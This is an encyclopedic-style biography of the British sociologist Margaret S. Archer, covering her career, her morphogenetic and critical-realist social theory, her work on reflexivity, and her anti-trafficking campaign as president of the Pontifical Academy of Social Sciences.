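# Margaret S. Archer, sociologist, critical realist and president of the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences

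## Her career from the London School of Economics to Lausanne

Margaret Scotford Archer (1943–2023) was a British sociologist. Sociologists read her mainly for her answer to the old problem of how to explain changes in institutions and inherited ideas, which shape what people do but were themselves made by people. She was the first woman president of the International Sociological Association, from 1986 to 1990, and was president of the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences from 2014 to 2019. In her last years she argued that a robot with artificial intelligence could in principle be a person and a friend. The International Sociological Association, in *Margaret S. Archer (1943-2023)* (2023), described her as sociology's main representative of critical realism, Roy Bhaskar's philosophy of science.

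She grew up as an only child near the Peak District in Derbyshire. At 15 she joined the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and helped to organise a march across England. Professors marched too, and she spent the walk questioning them about Marx, Weber and Durkheim, whom her school did not teach. "These conversations changed my life," Archer (2018) recalled in *Do sociology with interest*. The school had prepared her to read English literature at Cambridge, but after what she remembered as a very big row, she went to the London School of Economics (LSE) to study sociology.

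Archer took her degree at the London School of Economics in 1964. She spent her whole second year on the philosophy of science and of social science, with teachers who included Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos. Lakatos, who influenced her for life, taught that nothing finally proves or disproves a theory. In his view, scientists work within research programmes, each with a core of central claims surrounded by more specific hypotheses. A programme is in decline when its defenders keep inventing new hypotheses just to save the core.

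### The doctorate

The LSE assigned supervisors to its doctoral students. Archer turned down her first and got David Glass, a demographer who studied social mobility. As she told Mark Carrigan in *An interview with Margaret Archer about her life and work* (2022), she was already curious about what parents privately wished for their children. Glass wanted measurable factors that correlated with children's performance at school. Her 1967 thesis followed his approach, examining the educational aspirations of English working-class parents, how these formed and how they influenced children's achievement.

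The interviewer asked only what the parent wanted the child to become and wrote down the answer ("I want my son to be a doctor"). Archer turned the answers into a scale and cross-tabulated it with whatever objective measures she could find. Measures in those days, she said, were things like Chapin's Living Room Scale, which rates a family's status by its living room furnishings. She carried the data on punched cards, in a shoe box, to the LSE's first computer.

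An interview in Leytonstone, in east London, stayed with Archer. She met a mother of four, under obvious strain, in a room where damp ran down the walls. The woman hoped that one child would be a doctor, another a lawyer or perhaps an engineer who built bridges. Archer wanted to ask where these dreams came from and what sustained them, but the method did not allow for the question.

She never published the thesis, and when she discussed it later she talked about the method, not the results. Educational researchers took up her scale anyway, which embarrassed her further. She thought the work had little wrong with it by the standards of empiricism, the view that social science should stick to what it can observe, count and correlate. But she still called it "the only piece of work I've been entirely ashamed of".

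### Paris, Reading and Warwick

Archer had two jobs for much of this time. According to her *C.V. Professor Margaret S. Archer*, she supervised students at Christ's College, Cambridge, from 1964 to 1966 and tutored at the LSE in 1965–66. The philosopher and anthropologist Ernest Gellner had asked her to teach at Cambridge, which had no sociology degree, only a module within economics. In 1966, at 23, she became a lecturer in the new sociology department at Reading, where she stayed until 1973. Reading was close to Heathrow airport, which was convenient because for some years she spent three days a week in Paris and three in London. The return flight cost £14.

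In Paris she lodged with her godparents, studied at the École Pratique des Hautes Études and joined the research team of Pierre Bourdieu, who was becoming the best-known sociologist in France. Archer and Morgan (2020), in *Contributions to realist social theory*, date her postdoctoral period to 1968, though she was attending lectures in the city by 1966. Bourdieu explained much of social life through "habitus", the lasting dispositions that people acquire from their upbringing. Archer found him kind but thought the team's routine comic. At about eleven each morning everyone crossed the road to the same café, where they sat in assigned seats with Bourdieu at the head of the table and discussed a set topic. She also came to think that he wrongly assumed what was true of France was true everywhere. She was too junior to tell him so, but she hosted him in London, ran seminars with him at Reading,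 and hoped that seeing English schools and universities would unsettle him as Paris had unsettled her.

The centralisation of French education had unsettled her. She went to hear the famous Raymond Aron and found the hall three-quarters empty, because students could buy the lectures as a booklet. Fellow students told her the joke about the minister of education who looks at his watch and knows which page of Virgil every pupil in France is reading. In England, Leicester had reorganised its schools without asking the ministry's permission. In response to the student revolt of May 1968, the French government promised the universities autonomy to get the crowds off the streets, but within a year, as Archer saw it, took everything back.

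Archer wanted to know why the English and French educational systems differed and what kept them different. She first addressed the question in a 1971 book with Michalina Vaughan, and continued working on it at the University of Warwick, where she became Reader in 1973 and Professor in 1979. Her full answer, *Social Origins of Educational Systems* (1979), runs to 816 pages and compares two centralised systems, the French and the Russian, with two decentralised ones, the English and the Danish. She left out the United States because each state would have needed its own history. She wrote the book by hand beside her baby son's cradle, and said this was why she never noticed how long it was getting. In it she developed the morphogenetic approach, her method for explaining how social forms change or persist.

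### The International Sociological Association

UNESCO prompted the founding of the International Sociological Association (ISA) in 1949, as part of a plan to build up social science across borders. Its ordinary members were at first national associations rather than individuals. Specialist research committees came to run much of the programme at its World Congresses. As Jennifer Platt explains in *ISA Presidents and their Presidential Addresses*, the association's councils elect a president who serves from one congress to the next. Archer belonged to the research committee on education from 1966 and, as the ISA's *Past Boards* shows, followed Bourdieu as the committee's president.

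She rose in the association through editing. Tom Bottomore, a sociologist she knew from the LSE and the disarmament campaign, offered her the editorship of its journal, *Current Sociology*, over a drink. The journal specialised in "trend reports", surveys of research in one field with a long bibliography. It was nine issues behind, and the association stood to lose its United Nations funding if nobody cleared the backlog. Archer visited the outgoing editor in Paris and asked for the manuscripts. He produced two folders, each containing one sheet of paper, and one sheet listed the issues he had planned. Another time, an author's bibliography arrived as a filing-cabinet drawer full of cards. Archer (2014), in *Sociology for One World*, remembered typing it out on an old Remington and adding the accents by hand.

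Sources disagree on the dates of her editorship. Her CV and the British Sociological Association give 1972 to 1982, the International Sociological Association (ISA) gives 1972 to 1980, and Platt counts eight years. Archer wrote in 2014 that she had started in 1973, so the CV is not exact to the year, and the ISA should know the history of its own journal. An end in 1980 or 1981 therefore seems more likely than 1982, but is not certain.

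From 1982 to 1986 she chaired the ISA's publications committee, and she asked Martin Albrow, a former colleague at Reading, to help her found a journal, *International Sociology*. Both thought the leading journals too national in outlook. In Global Dialogue's *Personal Tribute to Margaret Archer (1943-2023)* (2023), Albrow recalled their rash promise to arrange translation from any language. The first issue, in 1986, had two papers from the United States and one each from Poland, India, Norway and Bulgaria.

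That August she travelled to the 11th World Congress in New Delhi hoping for a new vice-presidency in charge of publications. About three days in, a committee reported that the favourite for president was ineligible, and Archer was elected president. Some accounts, including Morgan's introduction to the 2020 interview, mistakenly place her election at the 12th World Congress. The International Sociological Association's *ISA Bulletin 42* (1986), from that autumn, lists her as president for 1986–1990 and has a photograph of her with the Delhi organisers. The confusion probably arose because she gave her presidential address at the 12th congress, in Madrid in 1990, at the end of her term.

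Archer and her colleagues deliberately held executive committee meetings in Eastern Europe and smuggled articles out of Bulgaria for publication. Daniel Bertaux ran a competition for young sociologists with panels in fourteen languages, and Spanish became the association's third official language. Looking back in 2014, Archer thought she had missed one problem, the growing number of research committees. Some came under the control of what she called "sitting tenants", and the association lost much of its common ground for debating where society was heading.

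In her Madrid address, "Sociology for One World: Unity and Diversity", Archer argued against another kind of fragmentation. Some sociologists wanted the discipline to grow out of local traditions; the Nigerian Akinsola Akiwowo, for instance, drew sociological propositions from Yoruba oral poetry. Archer found it ironic that sociology was splitting up just as the societies it studied were growing closer together. In the passages that Platt reproduces, she attacked as "imperialistic" the assumption that the human being is "merely a socio-centric product". If people were entirely the product of their societies, those from different societies might have nothing in common for a shared science to study. Archer based her case for one discipline on the view that humankind is "ultimately one and indivisible", and she wanted international sociology to help humanity act as a single, self-conscious agent.

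Her successor, T. K. Oommen, argued in 1994 that a world society with one culture and one civilisation was neither possible nor desirable. This does not contradict Archer, who had argued for a common humanity, not a common culture. Akiwowo's programme poses a harder problem for her argument. It aimed to draw on local traditions to develop propositions that would hold in many places, and a shared human nature is no reason to think that sociologists could reach such propositions without those traditions.

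### Critical realism and Roy Bhaskar

Archer believed that former presidents should step away, and in 1990 she did so and joined the circle that became the Centre for Critical Realism. Critical realism is a philosophy of science which holds that social structures are real and have causal powers, even though they depend on people. An education system exists only because people teach, study and pay for it, yet it limits what any one of them can do, whatever they believe about it. In one of Archer's homely examples, a young couple are sure that they can afford a heavy mortgage, and may even convince the bank. If their income is too small, they will still default, lose the flat and find the next loan harder to get. This interest in causes also separates Archer the realist from her 1967 thesis, which dealt with correlations. A correlation shows that two things go together, and a realist wants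 to know what produces it.

Bhaskar, the philosopher who set out the position in the 1970s, called himself an "under-labourer" for the social sciences. He would sort out general questions about what exists and how anyone can know it, and social scientists would do the research and supply specific theories.

Archer was tired of how often writers treated her as a sociologist whom Bhaskar had turned into a theorist. She told Morgan that too many accounts of her development began with "After she met Roy Bhaskar", a phrase that writers could use to mean whatever they wanted, "including female subordination and male domination". *Social Origins* came out in 1979, the same year as Bhaskar's *The Possibility of Naturalism*, and the two did not meet until the mid-1980s. She told Carrigan that she knew nothing of critical realism when she wrote *Culture and Agency* (1988), and that she first read Bhaskar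 very soon after its publication.

These are memories, and Morgan writes in the introduction to the same 2020 interview that Archer came across Bhaskar's work in the late 1970s and early 1980s. But the approach is already in the 1979 book, so the central point does not depend on anyone's memory. Archer also influenced Bhaskar, who thanked her in print in 1993 for saving him from the "duality of structure", an idea of the sociologist Anthony Giddens, whose theory she opposed. She did not join her approach to Bhaskar's philosophy until *Realist Social Theory* (1995), which she described as a pot-boiler and a clarification, with no intention of making a single original point. She and Bhaskar remained friends until his death, and she copy-edited his posthumous book.

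### Lausanne and after

In her later books at Warwick, Archer turned to how individuals think through their own lives. Britain's Economic and Social Research Council supported this work with a £209,069 fellowship from 1999 to 2002 and a £120,000 grant from 2003 to 2008. She retired from Warwick in 2010 and moved to the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL), a Swiss technical university, to head a project called "From Modernity to Morphogenesis". She founded the Centre for Social Ontology there in 2011, according to ISRF's *Professor Margaret Archer*. Social ontology is the study of the kinds of things that make up society.

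The centre was more a standing group of colleagues than a department. They met for a week each year and turned their discussions into books. From 2013 to 2017 they published a volume a year on whether modern society was giving way to a new form in which change leads to further change. A second series, which began in 2019, covered artificial intelligence, human enhancement and the future of the human being.

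Sources differ on when she returned to Warwick. Morgan gives 2016, but in May 2014 Times Higher Education's *Q&A with Margaret Archer* (2014) already introduced her as emeritus professor there and described the centre as "now based" in Warwick's sociology department. She had signed *On the Vocation of Sociology as Morphogenesis Intensifies* (2012) from Lausanne in October 2012, so she moved back between those dates. Morgan's date may mark the end of a formal tie to Lausanne. She directed the centre until 2017 and then served as its general editor. By 2020 the centre had moved again, to Grenoble.

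Academia Europaea, a Europe-wide learned society, elected her in 1993. She was a founding member of the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences in 1994 and of Britain's Academy of Social Sciences, held two honorary doctorates, and received the Oreste Benzi Prize, an Italian award, in 2020. In April 2023 the British Sociological Association gave her its Lifetime Achievement Award at its annual conference. She died on 21 May 2023.

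In *Margaret Archer (1943-2023)*, Carrigan, who began a doctorate under her in 2008 and became a friend, argues that sociologists have given her too little credit. He fears that she will be remembered in intellectual history only as the woman who elaborated Bhaskar and criticised Giddens. He describes readers who set her apart as a Catholic or as a member of a closed school, and others who use her ideas without crediting her. His one detailed example is a book he received for review, which used her three-part classification of theoretical errors without mentioning her. When Carrigan objected, the publisher acted at once, but the author agreed only to add a footnote insisting that his concepts were different. Carrigan also wonders how she would have fared had she belonged to the male club of British theorists.

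One book is weak evidence for a general pattern, and Carrigan himself grants that Archer had plenty of outward recognition. Even the Centre for Critical Realism, in *Margaret Archer 1943-2023* (2023), took care to call her a leading sociological theorist and not only a critical realist. But Carrigan's worry about Bhaskar has support from outside his own experience. Archer complained in 2020 that commentators had invented a biography for her that began with Bhaskar.

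## Her theory of society and of the internal conversation

Archer returned from Paris with a question about two educational systems made of the same parts. In the mid-1960s England and France both had schools, universities, teachers, students and textbooks. A ministry controlled nearly all of this in France, but nobody had that much control in England. Change came in small steps in England because teachers could try something new on their own and outside bodies could bargain with schools and colleges. In France most changes had to go through national politics. Long standstills gave way to bursts of legislation, and people occasionally took direct action.

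The leading sociologists of education were no help to Archer. Basil Bernstein in England and Bourdieu in France had both studied how schooling serves some social classes better than others. But Archer complained to Morgan that each wrote as if the system around him were a bland background, "like magnolia paintwork". They assumed that class influences schools in much the same way everywhere. If that were so, national systems would be alike, and nobody would need to fight over them.

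Archer turned to educational historians, among them Antoine Prost on France and Brian Simon on England, and found that people had fought over schools for centuries. Churches controlled most early schooling because they owned the buildings and supplied the teachers, and anyone who wanted a different kind of education had to challenge that control. In *Social Origins of Educational Systems* (1979) she argued that the English and the French did so differently. In England, religious dissenters and others founded rival schools. No side could drive out the others, and when the state stepped in during the nineteenth century, it had to join up existing networks whose owners meant to keep much of their independence. In France, the revolutionaries used state power against the Church's schools, and Napoleon built a new system from the top down. For Archer, this history explained why the English system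 was decentralised and the French system centralised.

It also explained why they kept changing in different ways. Once the French ministry held power over schools, anyone with a grievance about them had to take it to the ministry or to parliament. In both countries, churches that had lost control of education kept fighting for a share of it.

### The morphogenetic cycle

Archer generalised this account into a cycle with four points in time. At T1 people inherit a situation from those who came before them, with its institutions, positions and unequal chances. The situation gives some of them reasons to defend it and others reasons to attack it, and it makes some courses of action easier and others harder. This is structural conditioning. From T2 to T3 they act, bargain and fight. By T4 they have changed the structure or kept it as it was, usually without anyone getting quite what they wanted.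 She called the change structural elaboration, and T4 is the T1 of the next cycle.

She borrowed the word morphogenesis from the systems theorist Walter Buckley. *Morphogenesis and realist meta-theory* (2014) quotes her definition of it as processes that "tend to elaborate or change a system's given form, structure, or state". Morphostasis refers to processes that preserve that form, structure or state. The French government's retreat from its promises of May 1968 looks like morphostasis.

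Both the structure and the people change during a cycle, which Archer called double morphogenesis. A new national school system, for example, redivides the population into those who gain from keeping it and those who would gain from changing it, and most of them never chose their side. Some then organise and become what Archer called "corporate" agents, who have formed a group with aims and can bargain for them. The rest remain "primary" agents, who share a position but have no collective say.

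A researcher who uses the scheme works backwards in time. The question, such as why these two countries differ, usually arises at T4. The researcher then finds out who did what, with or against whom, between T2 and T3, but has to go back to T1 to explain why those people wanted some things and were determined to prevent others.

All this assumes that one can separate structure from agency, although Archer agreed that no structure would last if people stopped acting. Her method for separating them, analytical dualism, rests on the premises that a structure exists before the actions that change it and that the changed structure exists only after those actions. She added that each has properties the other lacks, such as the centralisation of an educational system and a person's ability to reflect.

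One of her examples, Cuba's literacy campaign, shows why the starting point matters. Suppose that in each round of a campaign everyone who can read teaches one person who cannot, so the number of readers doubles. A country that starts with 5 per cent literate reaches 10, 20, 40 and 80 per cent, and finishes in the fifth round. A country that starts with 50 per cent finishes in one. Even if the teachers are equally willing in both countries, the time they need depends on a literacy rate that they did not choose and can change only by teaching.

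Archer applied the same approach to culture in *Culture and Agency* (1988). Anthropologists had long described cultures as coherent wholes, a habit she called the Myth of Cultural Integration. E. E. Evans-Pritchard, for instance, wrote of a member of the Azande, an African people, that "he cannot think that his thought is wrong". Archer objected that this confuses consistency among a society's ideas with agreement among its members, who may not yet have noticed that their ideas clash, or may quarrel bitterly over a consistent doctrine. Anthropologists who merged the two could see no source of change within a culture, so they had to attribute change to outside contact or conquest.

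She expected the least change where ideas and institutions support each other, as Max Weber had found in ancient India and China. She followed the sociologist David Lockwood in separating whether groups get on from whether institutions fit together. She thought groups could hate each other for a long time without transforming anything if the institutions still fit.

### Conflation and the quarrel with Giddens

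Archer used the term "conflation" for failing to keep structure and agency distinct, and she thought most theorists of her day did this. Downwards conflation treats people as merely products of society. She put postmodernists here because, in her view, they reduce the person to language. Upwards conflation, as in rational choice theory, treats society as merely the sum of what individuals do and leaves out the circumstances in which they have to choose. Central conflation gives neither side priority but defines structure and agency in terms of each other, so nobody can separate them to study how one affects the other.

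She mainly criticized central conflation, above all in the work of Anthony Giddens. In his theory of structuration, structure exists only in what people do and in the "memory traces" that guide them. English grammar, for example, exists in people's speech and in their memory of how to speak, and every sentence they say both relies on the grammar and helps to sustain it. Giddens called this the duality of structure.

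Archer agreed with him on more than their quarrel suggests. Both believed that people make society and that society shapes them, and both gave unintended consequences a large role. She objected that his theory was of so little use in research. In passages quoted in François Dépelteau's *Relational Thinking* (2008), she complained that theorists like Giddens and Bourdieu "oscillate wildly between voluntarism and determinism" and cannot specify when people have more freedom and when they have less. For example, a French head teacher in 1965 had less freedom than an English one. To explain why, a sociologist has to describe the ministry's powers separately from how the head teacher responded to them. Archer also thought that people could not reflect on an institution, or try to change it, unless they could regard it as separate from themselves.

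Rob Stones, in *Refusing the realism-structuration divide*, replies that she misread Giddens and that the two theories are largely compatible. He is right at least about timing, since a follower of Giddens can say that yesterday's practices limit today's and can date the phases as Archer does. Archer and Giddens still differ over powers that nobody is using. For Archer, the ministry has the power to overrule a school even when it overrules no one, and this power is a fact about how the system is organised. Giddens would locate the power in what officials and teachers know and remember. Shaun le Boutillier (2008), in *Dualism and duality*, sides with Giddens for this reason. He argues that Archer has to prove that structures exist in their own right, that neither she nor Bhaskar has done so, and that Giddens never needed such a proof.

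### Whether structures are more than other people

Anthony King (1999), in *Against Structure*, took the same doubt further. He defended the interpretive tradition, in which sociologists explain social life through the meanings that people share. He argued that structure is not autonomous, does not exist before people act and causes nothing. He wrote that what Archer called structural conditions are "only other people". He examined the kinds of case she relied on, including the Cuban figures, relations between people and roles in an organisation, and traced the supposed structure in each back to what individuals had done earlier.

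King's argument is strongest on Cuba, because a literacy rate seems to be only a count of people who can read. Roles are harder for him to explain. He can say that a French minister's power consists of the readiness of officials and head teachers to obey, but they obey whoever holds the office and would stop obeying this minister the day after a resignation. Nobody can describe what they are responding to without mentioning the office. King could answer that the office exists only in their shared understanding, which is close to Giddens's view, but that understanding is already in place when a new minister arrives. Archer's claim that structure comes first in time therefore survives his criticism better than her claim that structure is a different kind of thing from people.

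Kieran Healy (1998), in *Conceptualising constraint*, also saw a problem with the second claim. Archer said that structures depend on activity yet have powers of their own, and Healy thought her account of this dependence left the relation between structures and activity unclear. He proposed to describe it as what philosophers call supervenience. On this view, a structure cannot change unless something about the people changes too, but it may still have properties that no individual has.

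Dépelteau went further than King and denied that structures affect anyone, even in part. In his view there are only people dealing with one another, and a "structure" is a set of dealings that stay similar for a while. He wrote that other speakers, not grammar, influence a speaker, by teaching, correcting, accepting or ignoring one another. Archer and her co-author, the Italian sociologist Pierpaolo Donati, called views of this kind a "flat ontology". According to Dorota Leonarska's introduction to Archer's work for Polish readers, *Wprowadzenie do twórczości profesor Margaret S. Archer* (2015), they replied that sociologists who look only at dealings between pairs of people cannot explain the context in which the dealings arise, or their effects.

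The philosopher Peter Manicas asked why structure and culture should count as causes at all if they can have effects only through people. Archer replied that her lights cannot work without the wires that bring electricity into her house, but nobody would conclude from this that the national grid and the generators are irrelevant. She also pointed out that Manicas described structures as "materials at hand" for people to use without explaining why these materials were within easy reach of some people and out of reach of others.

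The comparison shows that something can have effects of its own even if it works through something else. It doesn't show that social structures exist apart from people, which is what King disputed, whereas a power station is plainly a separate object from the wires. The point about reach is better, because it starts from a difference that Manicas also had to explain. *Social Causation* is an article on the philosopher Rom Harré's view that only people can be causes. It argues that if structures can cause nothing on their own, neither can people without structures, since someone with no position, rules or resources could do very little.

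### Concerns and the internal conversation

Archer agreed with Bhaskar that social forms have their causal power through human agency, but she thought critical realists had not explained how this happens. If a structure works through people, something must happen in them between the situation and the action. Many theorists explained this step by assigning motives to people from outside, such as class interests, a rational calculation of gain, or Bourdieu's habitus. Archer objected that people in much the same position act differently.

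In *Being Human* (2000) she began with what people care about. Everyone has to deal with three orders of reality. In the natural order, they have bodies that can come to harm. In the practical order, the world of tools and skills, they need to be competent enough at least to earn a living. In the social order, they depend on others for their sense of worth. Nobody can be indifferent to any of these, and the concerns they raise often conflict. A job that pays well and wins respect may ruin the worker's health. So people have to rank their concerns and settle on a way of life that they can bear and keep up, which Archer called a *modus vivendi*. Illness, age or war may force them to rank their concerns again and find a new one.

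She also held that a baby gains a sense of self by handling things and moving about, before it has any language. This was part of her argument against treating people as products of society, since on her account the self exists before society has had much chance to shape it.

Archer uses "reflexivity" to mean the ordinary mental ability to consider oneself in relation to one's social situation, and the situation in relation to oneself. People exercise it by talking to themselves, often in pictures as well as words, and they can be badly wrong. They work out what they care about, turn it into a project and then into a settled practice. Social structures matter to this process when they help or hinder the project, so high university fees are no obstacle to someone who doesn't want to study. Archer therefore explains an action in three steps: the situation a person is in, the concerns they bring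 to it, and the deliberation that leads to a course of action. She later used reflexivity and concerns in her account of what would make an AI a person.

She distinguished four modes of internal conversation. Communicative reflexives need to talk a decision over with family or friends before they act on it. Autonomous reflexives decide by themselves and go straight to action. Meta-reflexives criticise their own deliberations, doubt that much of what they can do in society will live up to their ideals, and are seldom content with the result. Fractured reflexives have internal conversations that add to their distress without leading to purposeful action. Archer told Morgan that most people use every mode on most days, but that one tends to dominate.

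### What the interviews found

Archer based these claims on in-depth interviews, in three books published in 2003, 2007 and 2012. Academia Europaea's *Margareth Archer- Curriculum Vitae* records that two of the interview studies belonged to a project for which she held a research council grant from 2003 to 2008. The method was very different from that of her doctorate, in which the interviewer in Leytonstone had written down one answer and moved on. Archer now asked people how they arrived at their answers.

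*Structure, Agency and the Internal Conversation* (2003) set out the modes of reflexivity. In *Making Our Way through the World* (2007), Archer compared people's modes with how their working lives had gone. Donati summarises the pattern in *What is a person?* (2024). Communicative reflexives tended to stay in the social position they started from, and autonomous reflexives tended to rise. Meta-reflexives moved sideways, and fractured reflexives followed paths as disjointed as their deliberations. A person's dominant mode was closely related to how dense and lasting their ties to family and friends had been and how close they had stayed to those people.

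Archer read the pattern as evidence that how people deliberate helps determine whether they move up, stay put or change direction. But the path they take could also shape how they deliberate. Someone who stays near home can talk things over with old friends, while someone who leaves for a better job may have to learn to decide alone. Long interviews help with this problem because people can describe how they reached a decision at the time, although they do so already knowing how things turned out.

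*The Reflexive Imperative in Late Modernity* (2012) dealt with young people and their families. Archer found that parents seldom agreed on how to live, so their children received mixed messages and had to choose among them. She thought meta-reflexivity was starting to prevail, at least among the most highly educated. More people were also becoming fractured, as Leonarska notes. Archer fitted both trends into a broad history in which communicative reflexivity went with traditional societies, where life changes little, and autonomous reflexivity with modern ones, where people leave their origins behind. She linked meta-reflexivity to a society in which change leads to more change. This history rests on much thinner evidence than the typology, because interviews can show how young people deliberate now but not how anyone deliberated two centuries ago. Donati also sees some wishful thinking in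 her forecast about meta-reflexivity. He writes that Archer clearly identified with meta-reflexives, and he calls her hope for them a utopia.

### Habit and relationships

Sociologists who side with Bourdieu think that Archer credits people with too much deliberation. They argue that much of what people do, and their sense of what is worth wanting, comes from habits picked up in childhood. Her own finding about family and friends gives them some support. If early ties strongly influence how a person deliberates, then upbringing has already had some of its effect before the internal conversation starts.

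Archer answered that habitus may have served many people well while children could expect lives like their parents'. Now that institutions and ideas both change rapidly, she argued, habits learned in one setting "can only mislead" in the next, and people have to think for themselves. This is the "reflexive imperative" in the title of her 2012 book. It is a good argument that habit is now a poor guide, but it does not show that people have stopped following habit, since they often go on doing what no longer works. To show that, she would have needed to find out how much of an ordinary day her interviewees spent deliberating, which is difficult to learn from interviews that ask them to deliberate aloud.

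Donati, who admired Archer and wrote *The Relational Subject* (2015) with her, argues in *Margaret Archer's theory of the human person* (2024) that she defined reflexivity as an individual mental activity and so underestimated relationships and networks. A family, a clan or a gang has its own ways of making sense of things, and these may shape its members' reflections more than she would admit. He grants that she never meant to describe individuals as self-sufficient, but thinks her wording makes it easy for readers to see them that way.

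Archer had already moved some way towards Donati's position. Mark Carrigan's *The Reflexive Imperative and Relational Reflexivity* (2013) traces the "relational reflexivity" of her 2012 book to Donati's influence. In their joint book, Archer and Donati treated a relationship as real, with effects on the people in it that neither could produce alone. But she still rejected the idea that relationships make the person. She held that people have relationships and think about them, whereas Donati held that people are partly made of their relationships.

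He supports his position with a study by Ferrito and colleagues, who interviewed men who had committed intentional homicide about how they lived with what they had done. The men did reflect on themselves, as Archer would have expected, but they rebuilt their sense of who they were largely by thinking about other people, especially their victims' wives and children. Some described feeling these relatives' pain in their own bodies.

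## Her work at the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences

Archer had long studied how people organise to change institutions, and in her seventies she tried to do it herself on behalf of the Catholic Church. The Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, which John Paul II founded on 1 January 1994, advises the Church on social questions. In his *Discours du Saint-Père Jean-Paul II aux participants à la session inaugurale* (1994), he reminded the first members that he had announced the plan in 1991, the centenary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on capital and labour. According to the Vatican's profile of the Academy, its purpose is to promote the social, economic, political and legal sciences "in the light of the social doctrine of the Church".

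The pope appoints the academy's members, 20 to 40 scholars who meet at least twice a year, according to the National Catholic Register's *British Woman Appointed by Pope to Head Pontifical Academy*. He also appoints the president and the chancellor. The chancellor also serves the older Pontifical Academy of Sciences, and The Southern Cross' *Cardinal Turkson to head pontifical academies of sciences, social sciences* (2022) records that the Argentine bishop Marcelo Sánchez Sorondo held the post from 1998 to 2022. Archer planned the main meeting of 2015, invited at least one of its best-known speakers and chaired the sessions that drew up its recommendations. Sánchez Sorondo received the pope's requests and also sent out invitations, so their work overlapped. It was also unclear which of them ranked higher. VICE News described him as senior to her, but she wrote in 2015 that she was responsible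 directly to the pope.

Archer described the Academy's members as unpaid academics with a duty to advise the Church on its social doctrine and how to apply it. Nobody inside or outside the Church has to follow the advice, and a paper given at a meeting does not commit the Academy to its views. *Human Trafficking* (Archer and Sánchez Sorondo, 2016), the proceedings of the 2015 meeting, carries a notice that the opinions are the participants' own. The Academy has influence because it can bring judges, police chiefs or a UN secretary-general to the Vatican, and because a pope who likes its proposals can put his own authority behind them.

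Archer had belonged to the Academy since its foundation. On 12 April 2014 the Vatican announced that Pope Francis had appointed her president. She succeeded Mary Ann Glendon, an American law professor and former ambassador to the Holy See, who had served two five-year terms. The Catholic Herald noted that Archer was the second woman in the post.

When Times Higher Education asked Archer how it felt to be the highest-ranking woman of Francis's papacy, she answered, "Let's face it, there isn't much competition." She had been "hurt and disgusted" by a Sunday Times headline about a grandmother of 71 who tackled slave traders for the pope, since no newspaper would call a male professor a grandfather. The Italian press instead gave her the title "Lady Margaret", as did Vatican Radio's *Pope Francis appoints Lady Margaret Archer head of Pontifical Academy* (2014).

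In the same interview she said that for 20 years the Academy had behaved like any other, "organising long meetings and publishing long books", but that under Francis its members were starting to be "facilitators and campaigners".

### Human trafficking

After Francis's election in March 2013, the Academy congratulated him and asked whether he wanted it to look into anything in particular. Earlier popes had told the members to carry on as before, Pepinster (2017) reported for Religion News Service. Francis started the campaign on 13 May with a few handwritten lines in Spanish to Sánchez Sorondo, asking the Academy to study human trafficking, the trade in people for forced labour, prostitution or their organs. The Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences (2017) later listed the groups it had brought together on the subject: bishops, police chiefs, international charities, religious leaders, young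 people, big-city mayors and judges.

Archer thought that governments focused on punishing traffickers and forgot about their victims. Times Higher Education's *Pontifical scholar calls for action on slavery* (2014) reports a talk she gave to Catholic students in London while Parliament was considering the Modern Slavery Bill. She said that victims whose needs the law ignored became "nothing other than witnesses". She had little faith in plans to compensate them with money seized from traffickers, because traffickers could move cash across borders as easily as they moved people. She called sending victims home automatically "political trafficking".

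She built the Academy's plenary meeting of 17–21 April 2015, "Human Trafficking: Issues Beyond Criminalization", around these complaints. In her introduction to the proceedings, she compared trafficked people with the slaves of earlier centuries, who could at least look forward to some formal process of release, however distant. People who escape a trafficker today usually have no papers and may not speak the language, so they can easily end up in a sweatshop or in street prostitution. If they testify in court, they typically get a short period of protection before the authorities send them back.

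John McEldowney, a law professor at Warwick, told the plenary that in 2011 British prosecutors won only eight cases of trafficking for sexual exploitation and none for other forms of exploitation. He added that the new Modern Slavery Act did not deal with repatriation.

Archer also wanted to reduce demand. Police go after the suppliers, but the money, which she put at $150 billion, comes from people who want cheap labour, sex or a kidney. Sweden and Norway had made it a crime to buy sex. She welcomed these laws but thought they could give the impression that the demand would always exist. She wanted to make the demand shameful, as campaigners had done with smoking, where she believed that changing attitudes had achieved more than penalties and taxes. The argument draws on her theory of social change. Tobacco companies had a vested interest in smoking, as some employers do in forced labour,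 and opponents needed ideas that could win the public over.

Smoking is an easier case, though. Smokers had their own health as a reason to stop, and everyone around them could see and smell the cigarette, whereas a shopper can seldom tell who sewed a shirt. Archer knew that the comparison did not show how to make demand shameful, which she had told the students in London was "the big unanswered question for the social sciences".

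The academicians at the plenary proposed a world anti-trafficking agency and an independent commissioner in each country. They wanted states to stop returning victims against their will and to give those who wished to stay a residence permit with access to the job market. They recommended that help not depend on whether a victim cooperated with the prosecution. To cut demand, they suggested a mark for goods with a documented supply chain free of forced labour, asked parishes to hand out organ donor cards so that fewer patients would turn to the illegal organ trade, and wanted every state to prosecute people who buy sex.

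People who otherwise agree about trafficking disagree about the last proposal. Its opponents argue that penalizing clients drives prostitution out of sight and makes it more dangerous for those who sell sex. A government that wants fewer migrants also has little reason to grant victims permits to stay, and officials worry about false claims. Archer expected resistance to the permits, and the academicians tried to address it by calling for better ways to tell trafficked people from other irregular migrants.

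### The UN goals

In her address to Francis during the plenary, Archer asked him to help persuade the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, to make the elimination of trafficking one of the new Sustainable Development Goals. Governments were due to adopt the goals that September, setting out what the world should achieve by 2030. The goals are not legally binding, but countries report on their progress.

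Jeffrey Sachs, an American economist who advised Ban on the goals, had explained the difficulties to the plenary that morning. The draft already had 17 goals and 169 targets, and it had been so hard to agree on that many governments refused to change anything in it. It did not contain the word "slavery". One target called for an end to the trafficking of children, and another for the eradication of forced labour, but Sachs thought the wording was unclear about adults. He recommended pressing for a few small changes and then for good statistical indicators. Archer wrote afterwards that he had sat with her for hours, drafting additions to take back to New York. She also wrote that trafficking "did not appear in the draft proposals", an exaggeration, since the target on children named it.

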